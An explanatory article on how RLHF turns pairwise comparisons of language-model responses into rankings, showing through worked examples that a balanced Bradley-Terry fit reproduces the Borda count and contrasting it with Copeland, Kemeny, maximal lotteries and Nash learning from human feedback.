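# Ranking a few candidate responses for RLHF: voting rules compared with Bradley-Terry reward models

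## From comparisons of responses to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model on people's judgments of its output. Most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary request. RLHF uses many such choices to score answers, and a training algorithm then adjusts the model to write higher-scoring ones.

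The usual way to turn choices into scores is to fit a statistical model called the Bradley-Terry model. But when several people compare a short list of responses, the situation is much like an election, and voting theory has its own procedures for combining individual preferences into a collective ranking. The two approaches often agree, but when they do not, someone has to decide which ranking the language model should learn from.

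### The RLHF pipeline

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the pipeline into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions, usually because they have trained it on written examples of good answers. Next, they give the model a prompt (a user's request), have it produce two or more responses, and ask an annotator which is better. The responses differ because the model draws its words partly at random. The developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Finally, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

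In this last step, developers maximise the average reward minus a penalty, which is a constant β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for text like that in its training data. In the ideal solution, the new probability of a response is its old probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. If two responses were equally likely before tuning and their rewards differ by 1, their odds afterwards are about 2.7 to 1 when β is 1, and about 22,000 to 1 when β is 0.1. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a small mistake about which response deserves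 the higher score can therefore become a large difference in what the model writes.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early example, InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. About 40 contractors supplied the judgments. The team used about 13,000 prompts for the written examples, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

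RLHF is now one of several stages of training. Lambert lists another, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Developers also replace many annotators with a language model, called a judge, that they prompt to pick the better of two responses. They still use comparisons to train for qualities that no program can check. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still counts the pairwise Bradley-Terry loss as part of the standard recipe.

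### One formula with three uses

The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a score s and makes the chance of a win depend only on the gap between two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the model to Zermelo, who wrote of "playing strengths" in 1929, and to Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper.

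Suppose response A has a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. The gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that A will win about 73 comparisons in 100. A gap of 2 gives about 88 in 100, and a gap of zero gives 50. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2 and 1, and a single Bradley-Terry score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

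To fit the scores, one computes a loss for each comparison,

loss = −log σ(s(winner) − s(loser)),

and looks for the scores that make the total as small as possible. With a gap of 1 in A's favour, a win for A adds 0.31 to the total and a win for B adds 1.31. Upsets are expensive, and each one pulls the two scores towards each other.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions under which the Bradley-Terry model describes annotators. Each response has one true utility. An annotator perceives that utility plus a personal bias, and the difference between the biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, disagreement between annotators is noise around the true utilities. That seems reasonable for a question of fact, but less so when annotators want different things from an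 answer.

The name Bradley-Terry refers to at least three different things. The oldest is a model that fits one free score to each item on a fixed list. Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from competing language models, is an example. Sun and colleagues report that it ranked 130 models using more than 1.7 million comparisons, with each model in over 26,000 on average. This kind of fit can't score a new model until someone has compared it with the others.

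A reward model uses the same loss, but it computes scores with a neural network instead of fitting a separate score for each item. The network is typically a language model with a small added layer that outputs one number. Ordinary RLHF data has too few comparisons to estimate separate scores. Each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N, according to Sun and colleagues. The network makes up for the shortage by using similarities between texts, which also lets it score responses that nobody has compared.

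Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate network. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the ideal tuned model and solved it for the reward. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of a response comes out as

β log(π / π_ref),

where π is the response's probability under the tuned model and π_ref its probability under the starting model. The extra term is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels from the gap. One can therefore put this expression straight into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the language model on the comparisons directly. The "implicit reward" is simply a measure of how much likelier the response has become. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the match with ordinary RLHF depends on an implicit assumption, but it starts from the same Bradley-Terry formula.

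Voting rules are directly comparable only to a Bradley-Terry model fitted to a fixed list of items. Both take a finite set of items and a record of comparisons, and return an order of those items. A reward model and a DPO-tuned language model also generalize to new responses, which voting theory by itself does not cover. If an experiment shows that a voting rule beats Bradley-Terry on ten items, the result is evidence about fixed lists, and extending it to reward models would take another argument.

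### Social choice and the comparison matrix

Social choice theory studies how a group should turn its members' preferences into one decision. In the textbook setting, each voter in a fixed set ranks all the items on a fixed list, and a voting rule uses these rankings to choose a winner or produce a collective ranking.

RLHF loosely resembles an election in which annotators are the voters and responses are the candidates. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists the differences. An election has a few candidates, while the space of possible responses is practically unlimited. Annotators compare pairs from a small subset of the responses instead of filling in complete ballots. RLHF also needs a score for any response, including ones that do not exist yet, rather than just a winner. Dai and Fleisig split the problem into aggregating preferences and generalising them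 to new text, and they observe that RLHF research had focused almost exclusively on generalising. Ranking a short list of responses to one prompt is closer to an election, because annotators can compare every pair and only the aggregation remains.

Many voting rules require only the comparison matrix, not the full rankings. The entry in row A and column B of this matrix is the number of times A beat B. This is convenient because RLHF data usually consist of comparisons.

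Fang and colleagues' account of the Bradley-Terry model's limits shows how it differs from a voting rule. For n items, a table of win probabilities has n(n−1)/2 free entries, one for each pair. A Bradley-Terry fit replaces them with n−1 free numbers, because one score can be set arbitrarily. This reduces three numbers to two for three items, and 36 to eight for nine items. Scores cannot reproduce, for example, a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. A voting rule starts from the table itself, but it also has to discard some information to produce a ranking.

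### Where short lists occur, and what "small" means

InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, rather than comparing two at a time. Ouyang and colleagues then split each ranking into pairs, which gave 6 comparisons for four responses and 36 for nine. When they shuffled these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because pairs from the same ranking are closely correlated. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in training. More recent datasets also use short lists, usually of at most four responses, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025).

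Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, generates a small group of responses to each prompt. *What Broke & Why* (2026) suggests groups of eight or sixteen, and *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) used eight. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts at a mathematics problem earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct attempts get +1 and the wrong ones get −1. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely. A program can supply the rewards for mathematics, but for an essay, one option is to derive them from comparisons within the group.

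Lists also arise after training, when a system samples several answers and must return one. *Compare to Correct* (2026) treats the choice as an election. It constructs two sets of rankings in which answers A, B and C receive 3, 2 and 2 first places. Counting first places elects A both times, but the two sets have different comparison matrices, which yield different winners. In practice, a sampled answer shows only a first choice, so the method has to approximate the rest of the ranking from the model's confidence scores.

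These problems can be small because they have few items, few comparisons or few annotators. Zhang and colleagues' figures for three public datasets of human preferences, including their own Community Alignment, show that a dataset can be small in one of these senses and large in another.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Median comparisons per annotator | Annotators per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
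| HH | 169,352 | 115 | unknown | 1 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 19 | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 67 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

Each prompt has only a few responses, but the datasets contain tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons. PRISM has far fewer comparisons than HH but thirteen times as many annotators. Both have only one annotator per prompt. This matters most for voting, because each prompt's comparison matrix contains only one person's opinion and there are no conflicting preferences to aggregate.

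The number of comparisons per annotator can also limit what a dataset reveals. Alignment datasets often do not record who made which comparison, and Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that this leaves about one bit of information per voter. They prove that one comparison from each of many voters is enough to find a response with nearly the highest average utility, but that two from each are needed, and are enough, to learn how unequally that utility is spread. The proof assumes that a voter's utility is a linear function of a numerical representation of the text, and that the researcher can choose the comparisons freely.

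### What every method has to settle

Turning comparisons into a training signal requires choosing which pairs to compare, how to combine the results, and how to score new responses. Ouyang and colleagues compared all pairs among the responses to a prompt, combined the results through the Bradley-Terry loss, and used the neural network to score new responses. A voting rule specifies only how to combine the results.

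The choice of pairs depends in turn on which responses are on the list, and no method of combining comparisons can pick a response that isn't there. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 language models. On average, 15% of the sets included at least one response that expressed traditional rather than secular values. When they instead asked for four responses representing diverse values in a single prompt, the figure rose to 60%.

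As for combining, three items and five annotators are enough to start an argument. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use an example with the colours red, green and blue, which can equally stand for three responses to one prompt. Two annotators rank them R, G, B, from best to worst. The other three rank them B, R, G. Each ranking contains three comparisons, which gives this matrix:

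| Wins of | over R | over G | over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | – | 5 | 2 |
| G | 0 | – | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | – |

All five annotators prefer R to G; three of them put B first, and the other two put it last. R therefore beats G by 5 to 0, and B beats both R and G by 3 to 2. The example is small, but no comparisons are missing. The comparisons are balanced, meaning that every pair has the same number, and no annotator is inconsistent. Fifteen different people who judged one pair each could have produced the same matrix.

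## When a Bradley-Terry fit and a voting rule give the same order

A Bradley-Terry fit to these fifteen comparisons gives R the highest score, and so does the Borda count, one of the best-known voting rules. Three other rules choose B, which a majority of the five annotators put first. That majority seems like a good reason to train the language model to write B. The example is small enough to run every method by hand and see where their results differ.

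### Four voting rules on the same fifteen comparisons

Textbooks usually define the Borda count on rankings. With three items, an annotator's first choice gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets none. Two annotators rank R first and the other three rank it second, so R gets 7 points. Three annotators rank B first and the other two rank it last, so B gets 6. Two annotators rank G second and the other three rank it last, so G gets 2.

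Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, equivalently defines an item's Borda total as the number of comparisons it won, which needs no rankings. The definitions are equivalent because an annotator gives an item one point for each item ranked below it. Adding up the rows of the comparison matrix gives the same totals: 5 + 2 = 7 for R, 3 + 3 = 6 for B and 0 + 2 = 2 for G.

The totals depend on how far apart annotators place two items, as well as on which one they prefer. The two annotators who prefer R to B put G in between, so each gives R 2 points more than B. The three who prefer B put it directly above R, so each gives B only 1 point more. R wins by 4 − 3 = 1, but without G on the list, B would have won by 3 to 2. Maura-Rivero and colleagues count this as a defect, because adding G changed nobody's opinion of R and B. A larger distance in a ranking is only weak evidence of a stronger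 preference here, because a language model produced the list partly at random, so whether a third response falls between two others is partly chance.

The Copeland rule ranks items by how many opponents each one beats by majority. B beats two, R beats one (G) and G beats none, so the order is B, R, G. R's 5–0 win over G counts the same as each of B's 3–2 wins. B is the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other item by majority. The Copeland rule always puts a Condorcet winner first because no other item can beat as many opponents.

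The Kemeny rule looks at whole rankings. It goes through every possible order of the items and picks the one that contradicts the fewest comparisons:

| Ranking | Comparisons that agree | Comparisons that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| B, R, G | 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 | 4 |
| R, B, G | 2 + 5 + 3 = 10 | 5 |
| R, G, B | 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 | 6 |
| B, G, R | 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 | 9 |
| G, B, R | 2 + 0 + 3 = 5 | 10 |
| G, R, B | 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 | 11 |

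The order B, R, G wins by a single comparison. Four items have 24 possible orders and nine have 362,880, few enough for a computer to check them all. Checking every order becomes impractical for long lists.

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over the items instead of a ranking. Its expected margin against any other distribution is at least zero, where the margin for a pair is wins minus losses. In this example, R has a margin of +5 over G, and B has a margin of +1 over both R and G. The maximal lottery puts all its probability on B, because any distribution that gave some probability to R or G would lose to B on average. Whenever there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery picks it with certainty.

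The maximal lottery gives more than one candidate a chance of winning when majorities form a cycle. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with three annotators who rank three colours R > B > G, G > R > B and B > G > R. R beats B, B beats G and G beats R, each by 2 to 1. The maximal lottery gives each colour a probability of one third, while Borda and Copeland both return a three-way tie.

All four rules can be computed from the comparison matrix alone, which is not true of voting rules in general. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives two examples, each with two voters. In the first, one voter ranks three items b, a, c and the other ranks them c, a, b. In the second, the rankings are a, b, c and c, b, a. Every pair is tied in both examples, so the matrices are identical, but a has no first places in the first example and one in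 the second. A rule that counts first places therefore cannot be computed from the matrix alone. The paper proves that, among rules that award points by position, only Borda and rules that rescale its points can be.

### The score equations

The Bradley-Terry fit uses the same matrix to find the scores that minimize the total loss. If A's score rises slightly, the loss for a comparison A won falls at a rate equal to the probability of A losing under the current scores, while the loss for a comparison A lost rises at a rate equal to the probability of A winning. Adding these rates over all of A's comparisons shows that the total loss changes at a rate equal to A's predicted wins minus A's actual wins.

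At the minimum this rate must be zero for every item. That gives one equation per item:

actual wins of A = Σ n(A, C) · σ(s(A) − s(C)),

where the sum runs over all opponents C and n(A, C) is the number of comparisons between A and C. The right-hand side is the number of wins that the fitted scores predict. The fit therefore gets every item's total exactly right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

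In the example n is 5 for every pair, and the equations are

7 = 5σ(s(R) − s(G)) + 5σ(s(R) − s(B))

6 = 5σ(s(B) − s(G)) + 5σ(s(B) − s(R))

2 = 5σ(s(G) − s(R)) + 5σ(s(G) − s(B)).

Setting G's score to zero, the solution is about 1.55 for R and 1.24 for B.

| Pair | Actual wins out of 5 | Predicted wins |
|---|---|---|
| R over G | 5 | 4.1 |
| R over B | 2 | 2.9 |
| B over G | 3 | 3.9 |

The predicted wins add up to 7 for R, 6 for B and 2 for G, as they must, but the prediction for each pair is off by about 0.9 wins. The fit gives R a 58% chance of beating B, although R won only 40% of those comparisons.

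No choice of scores could avoid this, because the gap between R and G has to equal the gap between R and B plus the gap between B and G. To match both R's 2 wins out of 5 against B and B's 3 wins out of 5 against G, B's score would have to be 0.41 above each of the other two. R and G would then have equal scores and a predicted 2.5 wins each, but R beat G all five times.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, turn this into a general test. For any three items x, y and z, the test adds the log-odds that x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Scores can match all three pairwise probabilities only if the sum is zero. In a cycle where each item beats the next two thirds of the time, each log-odds is log 2 and the sum is 3 log 2, so no scores fit. The example with R, G and B also fails the test even though its majorities contain no cycle,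 so the absence of cycles is not enough to make a Bradley-Terry model accurate.

### Why balanced comparisons give the Borda order

Suppose annotators compared every pair the same number of times and the fit gives A a higher score than B. Then A has a better predicted chance than B against any third item, because σ increases with the score gap. A also has a better than even predicted chance against B. A's predicted wins therefore add up to more than B's. Since each item's predicted and actual totals are equal, A won more comparisons than B. The same argument shows that items with equal scores have equal totals. Sorting by fitted score therefore gives the same order as sorting by total wins, which is the Borda order.

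The argument holds even when the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators poorly and gets every pair wrong, as it did above.

With balanced comparisons, the equations use only each item's total from the matrix, so two balanced matrices with the same totals get the same scores. If R had beaten B by 3 to 2, and R and B had each beaten G by 4 to 1, the totals would again be 7, 6 and 2, and the fit would again return 1.55, 1.24 and 0. But R would now be the Condorcet winner, and all four voting rules would choose it. The fitted scores alone therefore don't show whether a majority prefers R or B.

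Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the Borda equivalence in a slightly different setting. They assume a finite set of items, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and unlimited comparisons, so that the share of wins in each pair is known exactly. Each item gets its own unconstrained score, and there may be a small penalty on the sum of the squared scores. The penalty guarantees exactly one solution with finite scores. It leaves the order unchanged because the term it adds to each equation rises with the item's own score. The role of unlimited data is to make the comparisons balanced and the shares exact, so the argument also applies to the counts in a finite record that is exactly balanced. A small random sample of pairs will usually have uneven counts, and the equivalence then holds only approximately.

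The theorem is part of a study of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that influences a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who made the judgment. One of their examples has almost the same structure as the one with R, G and B. Item a has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Item b has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and item c has a value of 2 for everyone. Item a beats both b and c by 60% to 40%, and b beats c by 90% to 10%. The average values are 6 for a, 2.8 for b and 2 for c, so a comes first both by majority vote and by average value. But Borda and the fit both put b first, because b's large win over c outweighs its narrow loss to a.

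The methods agree in some common situations. With two items, every method here picks the one with more wins. If some set of Bradley-Terry scores matches the whole matrix exactly, the item with the higher score wins a majority in every direct comparison. The majorities then contain no cycles, and Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all return the order of the scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a related result about average utility. If people's utilities for each item vary around its average independently and in the same way for all items, the fit ranks the items by average utility (under a mild condition on the shape of the variation). The methods therefore disagree only when some items divide people more than others or beat certain opponents by unusual margins.

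The condition that each item gets its own free score is harder to meet outside short lists. A reward model computes its scores from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a reward restricted to a linear function of fixed features cannot implement Borda in general. Dong and colleagues explain that restrictions matter because a model must give two responses the same score if its features do not distinguish them, whatever the annotators preferred. A large neural network is much more flexible than a linear function, so the Borda result may be a good approximation for it, but the proof covers only the unrestricted case.

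### When annotators compare some pairs more often than others

Suppose annotators compare responses X and Y 30 times, and X wins 20. They compare Y and Z 100 times, and Y wins 90. Nobody compares X with Z. Y has the most wins, with 100 to X's 20 and Z's 10. Y also has a higher win rate than X, 77% to 67%. But 90 of Y's wins came against Z, a weak response, and Y lost two thirds of its comparisons with X.

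A Bradley-Terry fit adjusts for this. It puts X above Y by log 2, or 0.69, and Y above Z by log 9, or 2.20, which reproduces both results exactly. It also predicts that X would beat Z 95% of the time. This advantage over counting wins is why the method suits large collections of items that face different opponents. However, the prediction for X against Z is an extrapolation. If Z had some quality that people prefer to X's, the data would not show it.

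When some pairs are compared more often than others, using Borda requires deciding how to weight the results. One option is to calculate each response's share of wins against each opponent and add up the shares, so that every opponent counts equally. This requires at least one comparison for every pair, and the resulting order may differ from that of the Bradley-Terry fit.

Comparing some pairs more often than others can also change the fitted order, even when nobody's opinion has changed. In the example with five annotators, suppose the developers ask everyone about R and B four times instead of once, and each annotator gives the same answer every time. B now beats R by 12 to 8, which is still 60%, and the counts for the other two pairs stay the same. The fit now ranks B first and gives it a 55% chance of beating R. If the developers had asked twice, the fit would have tied B and R exactly.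 The Copeland rule gives B, R, G in every case, because repeating a question does not change which response the majority prefers.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain this by rewriting the Bradley-Terry loss. Apart from constants, the loss is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between each pair's actual and predicted win probabilities, weighted by how often the pair appears in the data. When no set of scores matches every pair, minimizing the loss tends to reduce errors on common pairs by allowing larger errors on rare ones. When a set of scores matches every pair, as with X, Y and Z, the weights don't affect the solution.

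Whoever chooses which pairs to compare has some influence over the ranking. The Stanford chapter warns that annotation projects may oversample certain kinds of response, such as long or controversial ones, and that this changes the voting rule that training implicitly applies. Developers may never notice, because the loss function stays the same.

If developers draw both responses in a pair independently from the starting model, common responses are compared with each other often and rare ones seldom. A response's own probability then cancels from its score equation, so the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by a Borda count in which each opponent is weighted by its probability. The Stanford chapter uses this to connect Borda with direct preference optimization (DPO), stating that DPO increases the probability of each response in proportion to its weighted Borda score.

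The score equations support the order of the responses, but they don't imply that probabilities rise in proportion to win rates. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and one wins 60% of the comparisons. With the penalty constant β at 0.1, the odds between them become 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, whereas proportional increases would make them 1.5 to 1.

### Two theorems that seem to contradict each other

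In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove that standard reward modelling ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists, under conditions they describe as realistic. According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, standard reward modelling implements Borda, which can rank a Condorcet winner second. Both results follow from the same score equations, but the comparisons that go into the matrix are different.

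Xiao and colleagues assume in their theorem that exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses. Different annotators may judge different pairs, and the judgments may form cycles. With one judgment per pair, every entry in the matrix is 0 or 1, and winning a comparison is the same as winning a majority. A response's total wins therefore equal the number of opponents it beats, so its Borda and Copeland totals are identical. The data are still balanced, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives the Borda order as before, which here is also the Copeland order.

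The theorem is about the majority in the labels, which can differ from the majority of annotators. Suppose the five annotators hold the preferences in the example, and the developers independently draw one of them at random to judge each pair. R always beats G, because all five annotators prefer it. R also beats B with a probability of 40%, and then it comes first. B beats both opponents with a probability of 60% × 60% = 36%. In the remaining 24% of cases, B beats R, R beats G and G beats B, and the fit gives all three the same score. The fit always ranks the Condorcet winner of the labels first if there is one, but this is R more often than B, and the annotators' majority preference for B can't be inferred from these labels.

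Xiao and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation for the practical success of RLHF. It seems weaker than that to me as an explanation,

 since it guarantees only that the fit reproduces labels that each record a single opinion. They acknowledge that the agreement with majority rule is "largely incidental" and results from the cost of hiring a second annotator for every pair.

A reward model may also pool comparisons that each have only one label. If a network treats two similar prompts in nearly the same way, it effectively combines their labels, and if different annotators supplied those labels, the combined record again contains proportions instead of zeros and ones. Dong and colleagues formalise this pooling for responses to the same prompt. When the features do not distinguish certain responses, the model can fit only their average win probability. How much pooling happens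 in a large reward model is an empirical question.

Xiao and colleagues also propose a way to follow the majority when several annotators judge each pair, which is to replace the votes on each pair with a single label for the majority's choice before fitting the model. Their theorem assumes that every annotator has a complete ranking and that no pair is tied, which can be ensured by an odd number of annotators or an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. Under these assumptions, the fit gives the Copeland order.

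In the example, the fifteen comparisons become three labels: B over R, B over G and R over G. B has two wins, R has one and G has none, so the order changes from R, B, G to B, R, G, even though the annotators and the Bradley-Terry formula are the same. The drawback is that the label for R over G no longer shows that the vote was unanimous.

Xiao and colleagues' proof has a gap, though it is easy to close. They find the minimum by setting the derivative of the loss to zero, which assumes that a minimum exists at finite scores. With one label per pair, a Condorcet winner wins all its comparisons, so the loss keeps falling as its score rises and there is no finite minimum. The penalty that Siththaranjan and colleagues allow solves this. Adding 0.05 times the sum of the squared scores to the total loss gives scores of about 1.76 for B, 0 for R and −1.76 for G, which is the Copeland order.

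### A choice between voting rules

When every pair on a short list has been compared the same number of times, an unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit ranks the responses in the same order as Borda. If the orders differ in an experiment, the likely causes are comparison counts that were not actually equal, a fit that stopped too early, or different ways of handling ties. Replacing the fit with Copeland, Kemeny or a maximal lottery can change the result, but the change is the same as if that rule had replaced Borda.

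Unlike a Borda ranking, the fit also gives the sizes of the gaps between responses, which reinforcement learning uses. If R and B were equally likely before training, the gap of 0.31 between their scores would make R about 21 times as likely as B when β is 0.1. That gap comes from R's lead of 7 wins to 6, in a group where three out of five people prefer B to R.

An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that training on preferences can implement Borda even when its designers intend to stay neutral about how to combine people's views. On a balanced list, anyone who keeps the usual loss is choosing Borda. In the example, Borda ranks a response that everyone puts first or second above one that three people put first and two put last.

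## What each method does when annotators disagree

Whether R or B is the better choice depends on why the five annotators disagree. Some of them may have misjudged which response is better, or all five may know what they want but want different things. The fifteen comparisons would look the same in both cases.

Reward modelling usually treats disagreement as error. Halpern and colleagues observe that this has worked well on tasks where people mostly agree. A different rule may be appropriate when people want different things.

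### If disagreement is noise

If annotators disagree only because they make mistakes, ranking is a statistical problem of finding the order that makes the observed comparisons most probable. That order depends on the kind of mistakes they make.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that annotators often misrank two responses of similar quality and rarely misrank two that are far apart in quality. The fitted scores make the observed comparisons most probable under this assumption, and they rank R first.

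The Kemeny rule gives the best estimate under a different assumption, that annotators pick the better response with the same probability p in every pair, where p is above one half. If a ranking agrees with k of the fifteen comparisons, the probability of all fifteen under that ranking is p^k × (1 − p)^(15 − k), so the best ranking is the one that contradicts the fewest comparisons. The order B, R, G contradicts one fewer than R, B, G, so if p is 0.7, the data are 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as probable under B, R, G.

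The Bradley-Terry assumption seems more realistic because similar answers are harder to tell apart, although a constant error rate may suit annotators who sometimes click without reading. But fifteen comparisons are weak evidence under either assumption. The best Bradley-Terry scores with R ahead make the data only about 8% more probable than the best scores with R and B tied. If the disagreement is noise, the data suggest that R and B are about equally good, and it would make sense to collect more comparisons if the difference matters.

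More data won't help in the same way if people want different things. Among 5,000 people in the same proportions, 3,000 would prefer B and 2,000 would prefer R, and there would be no true order to recover. Asking the same person the same question twice gives some indication of which case applies, because careless mistakes tend to change from one day to the next and settled preferences don't. (A shared bias, such as a weakness for long answers, would also persist.)

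### The case for following the majority

When there is no true order, people usually defend a voting rule by the properties it guarantees. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue for three: an item that a majority puts first should win, a Condorcet winner should win, and the choice between two items should depend only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Borda violates all three in the example with R, G and B.

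Copeland and Kemeny guarantee the first two properties but not the third. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more items, the only deterministic rules that satisfy independence and respect unanimous preferences are those that copy one person's ranking. Maximal lotteries avoid the theorem by choosing at random. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof by Brandl and Brandt that, under some technical assumptions, maximal lotteries are the only method that treats all voters equally and satisfies versions of independence and unanimity adapted to lotteries.

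The adapted independence axiom constrains which of two lotteries over R and B the group prefers, but still allows G to change how often R and B are picked. In the three-colour cycle from the previous section, the maximal lottery picks R a third of the time, but it would pick R every time if G were removed.

A practical objection is that open-ended prompts rarely have a Condorcet winner. For example, no single summary of the French Revolution will beat every other possible summary. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reply that there is always a Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside the group by majority. A model that only gives responses from this set still respects the majority in a useful sense, though the set may be large, as in the cycle, where it contains all three colours.

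### Three colours and one prompt

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested these ideas on Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. They used a single prompt, which asked for a favourite colour from red, blue and green, plus a version that left out green. For each simulated population, they generated 2,048 comparisons by drawing two colours and one person at random and recording which colour that person preferred.

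The experiment used three copies of Gemma. The first was fine-tuned as the reward model. The second was trained against it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The third was trained with self-play preference optimization (SPO), which is designed to approach the maximal lottery.

| Simulated population | Outcome of RLHF | Outcome of SPO |
|---|---|---|
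| Two people R > G > B, three people B > R > G | R with probability near 1 | B with probability near 1 |
| The same five people, without green | B with probability near 1 | B with probability near 1 |
| Three people whose majorities form a cycle | One colour (green) with probability 1 | About one third each |

Adding green reversed RLHF's outcome but not SPO's. In the cycle, the three colours were effectively tied, so small random differences in sampling and training decided which one came out ahead. The team had switched off the penalty for departing from the starting model, so even a tiny lead could grow until the model always chose that colour.

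All of these results match what one can calculate by hand from the voting rules. The outcome for the first population is unlikely to be due to chance, because each pair came up about 680 times, which is enough to detect a 60–40 split easily. But the tests covered only one model and three one-word answers, with one reported outcome for each method and population.

The two methods differed in more than their voting rule. RLHF used a learned reward model, while SPO used each colour's share of wins directly from the data. PPO ran for 4 epochs in RLHF and 30 in SPO. SPO training also rewarded varied answers more strongly, and the team filled a tenth of each batch with an even mix of the three colours. Both additions push towards equal probabilities, which are the expected result for the cycle, so I find the cycle result less convincing than the win for blue.

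### Nash learning from human feedback

SPO is a type of Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023. This approach treats training as a game between two language models that answer the same prompt, where a model's payoff is the probability that a person prefers its answer. The goal is a model that no other model beats more than half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution of this game is the maximal lottery when there is one prompt, a finite list of responses and no penalty for departing from the starting model.

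SPO searches for the solution by self-play. At each step it samples several responses from the current model, rewards each with its average win rate against the others, and updates the model. The reward is therefore a Borda count against the model's current responses, and it changes as those responses change.

The example with five annotators shows why this leads to B. Let g be the share of G among the model's current answers. Against G, R wins 100% of the time and B wins 60%, so R does better by 0.4. Against an answer of R or B, counting ties as half a win, B does better by 0.1. Overall, R's reward exceeds B's by

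0.4g − 0.1(1 − g) = 0.5g − 0.1.

If the three answers start out equally likely, R's reward is the highest by about 0.07, and training initially favours R, just as in RLHF. But G loses to both of the others, so its share falls. Once it drops below 20%, B has a higher reward than R, and B's probability eventually rises to 100%. With an ordinary reward model, R's score would still reflect its wins over G long after the language model had stopped generating G.

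Maura-Rivero and colleagues also summarise two earlier studies that used a real dataset of human-rated summaries. In both studies, a method from this family produced summaries that a language-model judge preferred to those from RLHF. These overall win rates are encouraging, but they don't show how the methods treat a minority that disagrees.

### The case for Borda

A majority can outvote a minority that cares much more about the outcome. Suppose the three annotators who prefer B gain x on average from getting B instead of R, and the other two gain y on average from getting R instead of B. B gives the group higher average utility only if 3x is greater than 2y, so R is better when the two care more than one and a half times as much as the three.

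Copeland counts every vote on a pair equally, which amounts to assuming that the two annotators who prefer R have as strong a preference as the three who prefer B. Borda counts the two annotators' preference double, which amounts to assuming that it is twice as strong. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the case. If B is a joke that three people find slightly funnier than R and two find insulting, R is the better answer. If R is a vague reply that everyone tolerates and three people find B very useful, B is better.

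Halpern and colleagues similarly describe Borda as rewarding broadly acceptable responses and penalising those that divide people. Its critics complain that this favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

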